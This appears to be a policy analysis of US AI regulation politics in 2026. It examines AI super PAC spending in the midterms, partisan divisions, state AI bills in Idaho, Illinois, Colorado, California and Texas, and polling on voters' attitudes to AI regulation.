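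### Industry money in the 2026 elections

A company that expects a law to be costly can help friendly candidates and pay for advertisements against hostile ones. The threat of such advertisements may influence even legislators who receive no money. If this pressure is what stops AI safety bills, we would expect companies to fight a narrow bill that restricts them as hard as a broad one, and to look for allies in both parties.

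Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, competed over AI in 2026. Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants a single, light federal framework that would override stricter state rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles federal filings. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from Oklahoma and Utah, founded Public First Action in response. Carson is a Democrat and Stewart a Republican, and their group supports tighter regulation. Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

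Each network has one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, which makes the totals hard to compare. Leading the Future said it raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. But the Federal Election Commission recorded receipts of $50.3 million for the network's main committee that year. Some of the rest may have been pledges or money held by the non-profit. By the end of the campaign, the network's committees had reported raising $80.8 million.

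The table below combines those filings with Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and a Bloomberg analysis in NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The reported spending of Public First's two arms comes from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
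|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | $140 million committed | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Total spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Reported spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15 million in support |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

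Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly chose candidates who were going to win anyway. Before the Texas primaries in March, it spent about $750,000 on Chris Gober and $510,000 on Jessica Steinmann, Trump-endorsed Republicans who both won outright. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that Public First's three Texas candidates all went to run-offs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake won all 74 of its races that had a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

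Both AI networks avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future then made one large exception, spending $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had campaigned for greater protection of children online. The defeat came in a Democratic landslide. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, thought the war with Iran and its effects at home mattered more to voters than technology did.

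Bores, a Democratic state legislator who ran in the primary for New York's 12th district, wrote the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. The act is close to what the narrow camp recommends, yet Leading the Future spent more against Bores than against any other candidate. Leaving fairness out of a bill evidently doesn't protect its sponsor from companies that dislike the rest. But the network particularly objects to state laws, so it might have been less hostile to the same duties in a federal bill.

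Bores lost in June, but it isn't clear that the advertisements defeated him. His supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that he was far from the front of the field when the attacks began, and *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) found that he gained support after they started. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" (quoted by Encode). Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman cancelled a further gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

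Money from these networks does not explain well why the parties disagree, because it went to both. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. Outside the Bores race, Public First's Republican arm spent more than twice as much as its Democratic arm. In Florida's 25th district, Public First spent money to help Scott Singer win the Republican primary, while Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November. Both networks backed Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma.

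Leading the Future also fitted its advertisements to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that one praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another called Gober a "MAGA warrior". The network had planned from the start to discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Voters who saw such advertisements learned nothing from them about which party favours AI regulation.

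Personal donations were less balanced. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. The money could make Republican leaders less willing to regulate, but the donors may equally have chosen a party that already agreed with them.

Evidence on state bills is thinner. An Economist report published in Hindustan Times says that California's and New York's laws on frontier models would have had higher penalties and more liability without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future. Leading the Future was only weeks old when California's governor signed SB 53, so companies' ordinary lobbying probably mattered more there. It had more time in New York, where the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Both governors are Democrats, which again suggests that industry pressure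 weakens laws without dividing the parties.

In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship. Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Donalds eventually supported state rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. The state's legislators had failed to pass an "AI bill of rights" proposed by Ron DeSantis, the sitting Republican governor, but no good evidence shows that the network's money was the reason.

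Money may still do a lot to prevent legislation. A bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so its opponents only need to stop it at one of these stages. A donor who persuades a few senators from each party can block a bill without making the parties disagree more.

### Divisions inside each party

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Although they agree on little else, they warned about the unchecked power of technology "oligarchs" and called for urgent legislation to slow AI down.

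Bannon belongs to a populist group of Republicans who distrust large technology companies. Hawley is its most active legislator on AI, and Marsha Blackburn has worked mainly on protecting children. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser, David Sacks, represented "Big Tech". Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement instead. Sacks and his allies in venture capital think safety warnings help the largest AI companies get rules that suit them. They also expect faster development to help the United States beat China.

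After the midterms, the populists blamed the party's alliance with technology companies for some of its losses. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where the party needed it to.

Democrats are similarly divided. Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them in the Senate, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Others prefer more conventional measures. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a bipartisan select committee. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who received almost $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, stressed the need to preserve American innovation.

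The party's leaders have tried to keep both groups. In January advocacy organisations complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, that the heads of his new AI commission had deep ties to the industry (Axios (2026)). Leading the Future later endorsed one of them, Josh Gottheimer, and another, Valerie Foushee, won a close primary with $1.6 million from Public First. In September Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort funded by Conway to repair relations between Democrats and the technology industry.

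These divisions do not match the dispute over scope. Hawley wants a broad agenda with strict duties, while John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower bill about catastrophic risk. Johnson preferred to begin with a summit. Among Democrats, Sanders talks about jobs and children as well as extinction, but a ban on superintelligence would be a very narrow and extremely demanding law. Legislators can therefore agree on which harms to address and still disagree on how far to restrict the companies.

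Carson told The Economist that, to win votes from both parties, supporters of regulation may have to compromise on how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model and on whether a bill should cover only existential risks, such as biological weapons, or also liability and children's use of chatbots. In his view, then, breadth matters, but so does the government's power.

### The case for a partisan route

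Some supporters of AI safety would accept a division between the parties. They argue that a cause gains money, campaigners and committee time when a party adopts it, and that everyone can approve of a bipartisan cause and then ignore it. The 2024 Senate roadmap had support from both parties but led to very little.

Congress has also passed major laws with only one party's votes. The Senate passed the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, by 60 votes to 39 in December 2009 without any Republican votes. Even without a majority, a party can publicise an issue and prepare legislation for when it returns to power.

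A former member of Biden's White House technology staff makes a related case in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*. The writer helped with Biden's executive order on AI and came to believe that the staff had developed policy without building political support for it. Few Americans knew enough about AI to demand such rules, so the work had no public mandate, and the Trump administration quickly dismantled it. By August 2026 voters were angry about data centres and technology companies, and the writer urged Democrats to take up the issue as their own.

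This is a good argument for building public support, but Democrats would still lack the votes. They had 60 Senate seats and the presidency when the Senate passed the Affordable Care Act. In January 2027 they will have neither, so even abolishing the filibuster would not let them pass an AI law alone before 2029. They also do not yet agree on licensing or liability.

Until then, a Democratic Congress can use powers that don't need Trump's signature. National Law Review predicts hearings, demands for documents and testimony from executives in early 2027. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. Congress could also add AI provisions to the annual defence bill or a spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto, although the provisions would still need Republican votes in the Senate. States controlled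 by one party can pass their own laws, as California did.

A partisan strategy could also be preparation for 2029. Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support "a pause of some kind". If one of them wins, the party might pass a strong law. But it would have to wait more than two years while the models improve, and by then Republicans might have made opposition to AI safety part of their platform.

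Opponents could also repeal the law later, although a statute is harder to undo than Biden's executive order, which Trump cancelled with a signature. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate and health law, without Republican votes in 2022, and Republicans cut back many of its clean-energy tax credits in 2025. The Affordable Care Act survived a Republican attempt at repeal in 2017, partly because millions of people would have lost their insurance.

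A weapons test would have no group of beneficiaries to defend it, because nobody can identify the people it saved from an attack that never happened. A law that also paid for retraining or let patients appeal against automated decisions would have beneficiaries who would notice if Congress tried to repeal it. Supporters of a partisan route therefore have a reason to want a broad law, even if its extra provisions win no Republican votes.

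## Whether fairness provisions split legislators: the evidence of state bills

Congress has passed too few AI laws to test these explanations, but state legislatures have passed many. According to NPR Illinois (2026), legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI this year, and Republicans and Democrats were cooperating on it while Congress was stuck. For some questions about how much support a fairness provision gains and loses, we can count their votes instead of guessing.

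Jacobson and colleagues made the closest study of these votes and also explained why the parties rarely fought over AI before 2022. They surveyed state legislators, then followed several bills through hearings, amendments and floor votes to find where the parties split.

### What legislators believed in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. Their answers to general questions showed little sign of party conflict. Of the respondents, 96% wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that they would not be too hard to address.

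The pattern was different for questions about particular uses of AI. The table shows the share of each party who thought the risks of each use outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Predicting where crime will occur | 51% | 18% |
| Recommending products, news and other content | 53% | 48% |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% |
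| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The two widest gaps are on defence and policing, which is evidence against the idea that security unites the parties. The policing result is harder to interpret because the question told legislators that, according to civil rights groups and some researchers, these systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods. Republicans and Democrats may have been reacting to that claim about race as much as to police use of AI. The weapons question didn't mention race. It set the safety of soldiers against the danger of an arms race, and the gap was slightly larger.

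A supporter of the narrow agenda could answer that these questions concern how American forces and police should use AI. The survey had no question about the separate problem of stopping a terrorist from using a model to design a virus. That reply is fair, but it limits what "security" can include. A bill on weapons tests might keep Republican support that a bill restricting military AI would lose.

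Legislators also disagreed about how to regulate. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and 8% wanted industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support spending on the government's own AI expertise. But the parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% of all legislators supported.

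The survey included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance could have hidden a real difference of around 20 points on the question about social and ethical risks, but it is very unlikely to have produced the gap on weapons. The response rate of about 2% is a bigger problem, because people who answer an email about AI policy may be unusually interested in it. The sample resembled the country's legislators in sex and length of service but had too many Republicans, and nobody from California or Texas took part. All the respondents answered before ChatGPT made AI a subject that most voters had heard of.

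### Idaho: removing the word "bias"

For the second half of the study, Jacobson and colleagues chose four cases from the few AI regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They left out laws that only set up a task force or encouraged the industry, since both parties find those easy to support.

The first case concerns software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 Representative Chaney, an Idaho Republican, proposed requiring anyone who used these tools to show first that the tools were free of bias. Jeff Clayton, the director of the American Bail Coalition, helped draft the bill. The coalition is a trade group for companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts release people without bail.

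Supporters told a House committee that the software could let racial bias into the courts. Another representative denied that it was racially biased. A spokesman for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers thought the danger from algorithms was theoretical and the existing bail system, which favours people with money, was the more serious injustice.

Chaney and Clayton then changed their argument, saying that the public should be able to see how the software weighed each factor, whatever people thought about racial bias. The committee narrowly approved the bill, and Chaney agreed to amend it. The final version dropped the requirement to show that a tool was free of bias. It opened the records behind the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

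This is the study's best evidence that a fairness provision can lose a bill votes, because it compares two versions of one bill in one legislature within a few weeks. But the amendment removed a difficult technical task along with a controversial subject. Legislators had also questioned whether anyone could prove that software was free of bias, so a member with no objection to racial fairness might have voted against the first version for that reason.

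Testimony from the ACLU, a civil rights group, also helped win over sceptical Republicans. Its representative described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions, and this example of how the state government treated its residents interested some members who had opposed the bill.

### Illinois: from notice to racial reporting

In the same year, Illinois became the first state to regulate AI in hiring. Its law required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse a video interview. Representative Williams, the Democrat who presented the bill in the House, said both parties could support notification for any technology. A Republican, Representative Davidsmeyer, agreed that it was a good "personal protection bill", and it passed with votes from both parties.

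Another Democrat, Representative Flowers, worried that it was too weak. She argued that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination and could help employers justify using the software.

Two years later, the legislature took up an amendment aimed at bias. An employer that relied solely on AI to decide who got an in-person interview would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state department. The amendment had no enforcement provisions. Its best-known defender was a Republican, Representative Wheeler, who pointed out that employers would face no fee, application or certificate, and called the measure "dipping our toe in the water".

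The amendment passed, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Some legislators thought even its reporting requirement was too much to ask of small businesses. The first law concerned privacy and the amendment concerned race, so the loss of Republican votes is consistent with the view that fairness divides the parties. But the loss was small, and the amendment also created paperwork that the first law had not, which may explain some of the opposition.

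### Colorado: insurance and facial recognition

In 2021 Colorado's legislature considered a bill requiring insurers to test whether their algorithms and data discriminated against protected groups, and to report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve organisations concerned with civil rights, consumers or economic justice supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how common racial bias was in insurance, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should correct it. They then voted along party lines, with Democrats in favour.

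A year later, a bill in the same state temporarily stopped police and public schools from acquiring facial recognition technology, set interim rules and created a group to develop permanent ones. Six academics gave evidence on how well facial recognition works and whether it is biased, and all six supported the restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed them, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition. The state's association of police chiefs favoured a pause.

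Republicans split on the bill instead of uniting against it. Its Republican supporters included some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

| Case | Harm that the debate centred on | What the law required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Secret software in the courts | Public access to records | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Applicants' privacy | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
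| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Reports on race and ethnicity | A few Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Racial discrimination in insurance | Insurers' own tests and reports | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several, including racial bias | A pause on purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

The two Colorado cases are hard to explain by the size of government alone. A purchasing ban is stricter than a duty to test and report, yet more Republicans voted for the ban, even after hearing a good deal about racial bias. That argument evidently put off fewer Republicans when it was one of several and came from researchers.

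### Choosing the field in which to fight

Jacobson and colleagues call a sponsor's choice of policy field "subsystem shopping". A subsystem consists of the committees, agencies, lobbyists and experts that usually handle a subject such as insurance or criminal justice, and the solutions they favour.

In Idaho, Chaney presented his bill as a limit on government use of opaque technology rather than as criminal justice reform. In Colorado, the sponsors wrote the facial recognition bill to cover schools as well as police, which made the debate less like the usual one about crime. The insurance bill, by contrast, could not avoid the long-running dispute between insurers and consumer groups.

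Sponsors of a hiring audit could likewise present it as a right for applicants of any race to know whether faulty software had rejected them, rather than as a civil rights measure. But if the audit still compared selection rates by race, opponents would notice that in the bill, as they noticed the racial reporting in Illinois.

The researchers also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Both parties voted to require notice to job applicants, perhaps for opposite reasons. Democrats may have seen it as a first step towards stronger rules, and Republicans as a way to avoid them or as the state's approval for using AI in hiring. If so, they disagreed from the start, and the 2021 amendment only made the disagreement visible.

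This complicates the argument for leaving fairness provisions out of a bill. If soft rules pass because each party expects them to lead to something different, a narrow bill with soft rules could win votes from both parties and then divide them as soon as its supporters try to strengthen it.

### What the four cases cannot separate

The insurance bill differed from the facial recognition bill in its subject, the duties it imposed, its witnesses and who would bear the cost. Private insurers would have paid for the insurance bill, while the facial recognition bill restricted public agencies. Any of these differences could explain why more Republicans supported the facial recognition bill.

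Cost to established businesses could explain the results about as well as fairness does. Insurers and employers already had lobbyists whom Republicans listened to, while AI developers such as Clearview were new to state politics. In the survey, Republicans also placed considerably more importance than Democrats on hearing from private companies. In Idaho, the best-organised business wanted regulation because the software threatened its income, and Republicans supported the regulation. If this explanation is right, requiring a hiring audit would lose Republican votes mainly because employers would have to pay for it.

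The study also covered only enacted laws, so it could not include a bill that failed because of a fairness provision. Its four cases may therefore understate how much such provisions hurt a bill's chances. Colorado's insurance bill could pass on a party-line vote because Democrats controlled the legislature. In a divided legislature, the same vote would have defeated the bill, and the study would not have included it.

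*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of state bills. According to Grossmann's summary in *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in?*, it found that party alignments help explain where AI laws on consumer protection appear, but not where those on economic development do. Consumer protection includes fairness, but it nearly always imposes duties on businesses too, so this study also leaves it unclear whether legislators divide over fairness or over those duties.

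### Colorado's discrimination law and its replacement

Colorado passed the most ambitious fairness law of the period in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on hiring and lending. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". Businesses could show that they had done so by running a risk management programme, assessing each system's impact and reviewing it every year. They also had to tell people when AI was involved, let them correct wrong data, and let them appeal against an adverse decision, to a human if technically feasible.

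All nine sponsors of the Colorado bill were Democrats, but Senate Republicans were divided on it. The names in Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* show that 18 Democrats and five Republicans voted for the bill on 3 May, while four Democrats and seven Republicans voted against it. After the House amended it, the Senate passed it again by 28 votes to 7. Democrats had only 23 seats, so at least five Republicans must have supported the final version too. If fairness provisions reliably drove Republicans away, a law devoted to fairness should have won almost none of them.

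The House vote was much more partisan. According to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024), 39 Democrats and two Republicans voted yes, and six Democrats and 16 Republicans voted no. But not all of the opposition came from Republicans. The Colorado branch of the AFL-CIO also testified against the bill in a House committee (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

The law never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations, and technology companies and the state's attorney general came to consider it unworkable. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. That May, a Republican's motion on one of the bills lost four to three in a Senate committee, with every member voting with their party, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). Legislators managed only to postpone the law until 30 June 2026. A working group appointed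 by the governor then negotiated a replacement, which the legislature adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary.

As in Idaho, legislators writing the replacement dropped the duty to prevent discrimination but kept the transparency duties. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, lists the duty of care and the risk management programmes among the provisions removed. The replacement also left out a diversity provision that the U.S. Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

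The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires businesses, from January 2027, to tell people when AI materially influences a decision about their education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. Someone who gets an adverse decision can ask for an explanation, correct false data and request a human review. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

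Republican support had grown. Only one senator voted no, so at least 11 of the 12 Republicans voted yes. Democrats held 43 seats in the House, so at least 14 of the 57 yes votes there came from its 22 Republicans. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists Mark Baisley, Rod Pelton and Janice Rich, three Republican senators who had opposed the 2024 act, as co-sponsors of the new one.

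Removing the fairness provisions may not explain this change, because Republicans faced a different choice in 2026. In 2024 they could vote for a new regulation or for none. By 2026 a strict law was about to take effect, and the bill would replace it with a lighter one, so a Republican who opposed all AI regulation had a good reason to vote yes. Baisley, one of the legislature's firmest opponents of regulation, praised the bill because industry leaders "can live with this", according to TSS Colorado's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

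The replacement was also no narrower in most respects. It still covers jobs, housing, credit and health care, which are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Colorado's Republicans accepted a law on the social effects of AI once it stopped requiring businesses to look for discrimination. The vote does not show whether they disliked the subject of that requirement or its cost.

Support on the left was reluctant. The state's AFL-CIO called the bill perhaps the best available but objected to the loss of the discrimination analyses. It also wanted to remove a clause that, until 2030, gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before the attorney general can sue. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reported that Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, voted yes while calling it "a bill that does nowhere near enough"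 and promised to return with a stronger one in 2027. This resembles the pseudo-consensus that Jacobson and colleagues described, since conservatives voted for the law as a limit on regulation and progressives treated it as a first step.

Other states are moving the same way. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) cites a similar bill in Connecticut and disclosure rules in California, Illinois and New York City. Disclosure may attract both parties, but Democrats run most of these places and could have passed stricter rules alone, so doubts within their own party partly explain their retreat from audits.

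### California's narrow bills

California offers the opposite test, because its best-known AI bills focus on catastrophic risks. SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting.

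Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. A California Legislature committee analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor", meaning that it imposed lighter duties, since both bills dealt with catastrophic risk. Under the final version, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Employees who warn of catastrophic dangers gain legal protection. Developers have 15 days to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million, according to Hindustan Times.

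SB 53 passed the California Senate by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists all ten Republican senators among those in favor. The vote is weaker evidence for the narrow strategy than it first appears, because the bill did not yet make companies publish how they managed catastrophic risk. The version the senators approved protected employees and planned a public computing cluster. It was titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", and FastDemocracy's *CalCompute* (2025) still showed that title in July.

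Wiener added that duty over the summer. One version also required independent audits from 2030, but a later amendment removed that requirement. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the votes on the final text as 59 to 7 in the Assembly, with 14 members not voting, and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The totals are not broken down by party, but Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats, so every yes vote could have come from a Democrat. At least five senators who had supported the bill in May must have voted against it in September. If all eight opponents in the Senate were Republicans, which seems likely, no more than two Republican senators supported the final bill.

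The obvious change to SB 53 after all ten Republicans voted for it was that it now imposed duties on AI companies. Legislators had not added a hiring audit or a clause on race. The public computing project was supposed to promote AI that was "equitable" as well as safe, but it was already in the bill when the Republicans voted for it. SB 53 therefore suggests that a narrow bill can lose bipartisan support simply because it starts to regulate companies.

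### Whether the narrow laws won more votes from the minority

| Bill and vote | Main subject | Republican votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024, Senate | Discrimination | 5 of 12 |
| Colorado 2024, House | Discrimination | 2 of 18 who voted |
| Colorado 2026, Senate | Notice and human review | At least 11 of 12 |
| Colorado 2026, House | Notice and human review | At least 14 of 22 |
| SB 53, Senate, May 2025 | Whistleblowers and public computing | 10 of 10 |
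| SB 53, Senate, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Probably 0 to 2 of 10 |

These votes do not show that laws on catastrophic risk win more Republican support than laws on fairness. Colorado's discrimination act won a larger share of Republican senators in 2024 than SB 53 probably did in its final form. This is not good evidence that fairness provisions attract Republicans, because California's Republicans may be less willing to vote with Democrats. The clearest pattern is that Republicans preferred lighter duties on both subjects. Colorado's facial recognition law is an exception, and the state's insurance law suggests that a light duty is not enough to win them over when the debate is about race and a powerful industry objects.

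The comparison doesn't include party breakdowns of the votes on SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act or Texas's 2025 AI law, though the contents of the New York and Texas laws are still useful. New York's law requires faster disclosure and allows larger fines than California's. A Democratic legislature passed it without needing Republican votes, so its passage is weak evidence of how sponsors could win them.

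Texas is more informative, because Republicans controlled its legislature. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored the state's AI law, began with a bill much like Colorado's, which also required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 he replaced it with a less strict one. The law Governor Greg Abbott signed still forbids anyone to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, but under it unequal results alone do not prove intent. It also bans systems designed to encourage self-harm or to produce child sexual abuse images.

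A Republican state thus passed a law that explicitly mentions discrimination, but it rejected liability for disparate impact, which civil rights groups want in federal law. Sponsors in Congress might find some Republicans willing to forbid deliberate discrimination by AI, but civil rights groups could reasonably answer that existing law already forbids it.

Colorado's 2024 bill also lost votes within its sponsors' own party. Suppose a similar federal bill came before the next U.S. Senate, with 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, and each party divided as it did in Colorado's Senate. About 46 Democrats and 18 Republicans would vote yes, giving the bill 64 votes. If the parties divided as in Colorado's House, about 49 Democrats and five Republicans would vote yes, and the bill would fail with 54 votes, short of the 60 it needs. State legislators are a poor guide to how U.S. senators will vote,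 especially under a president who opposes such laws. But in both calculations the bill loses between seven and ten Democrats, and its sponsors would need that many more Republicans, on top of the four they would need even if every Democrat voted yes.

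## Whether voters divide in the same way: surveys and framing experiments

In Colorado and California, Republican legislators seem to have cared at least as much about the burden a bill placed on companies as about the harm it addressed. Their voters may weigh these concerns differently. Reports on polls often fail to distinguish how worried people are about AI, whether they want more regulation in general, and whether they support a particular rule. A voter can fear AI but oppose regulation because she distrusts the officials who would write it, or want more regulation but dislike a specific rule such as the hiring audit. Answers about particular rules are the most useful to a bill's sponsor but the hardest to collect, because the pollster first has to explain the rule.

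### Worry about AI

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI to much the same extent. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Both figures include independents who leaned towards the party.

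Democrats and Republicans have moved closer together since 2023 in how worried they are. The share of worried Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party, but their share fell by nine points after 2023 to 50% in 2025, which implies that it was about 59% in 2023. The gap between the parties therefore shrank from about 13 points to one.

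People answer slightly differently when asked about the country. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years. Among Democrats, 45% expected a negative effect, compared with 38% of Republicans. Few in either party expected a positive effect.

A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, asked what the government should prioritise. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to stress environmental harm.

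These answers do not fit the usual contrast between a politically safe narrow agenda and a divisive broad one. Majorities of both parties care about loss of control, which belongs to the narrow agenda, and about jobs, which belong to the broad one. The parties differ over competition with China, a standard part of the security framing. A sponsor who wants to reassure Democrats might do better to talk about human control than about beating China.

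### Trust in government and support for regulation

In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. The pattern reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. Pew headlined its article as a difference in views on regulation, but the question was about trust.

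The gap is weak evidence of how many people in each party want regulation. Trump had been president for two months, and a Democrat who wanted strict rules but expected his administration to write bad ones would have told Pew that she did not trust the government. A later poll, described in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, has the same limitation. It found that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure the proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided.

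In polls, majorities of both parties usually favour more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Other polls from 2026 report results by party. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI for *The Economist* at the end of May, and the Associated Press and NORC published results for a similar question in October. In July, a Rutgers-led team surveyed 5,154 adults for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely Georgia voters in mid-October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

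| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Rutgers University, July | Regulate AI strictly because of its potential risks | 62% | 57% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% |

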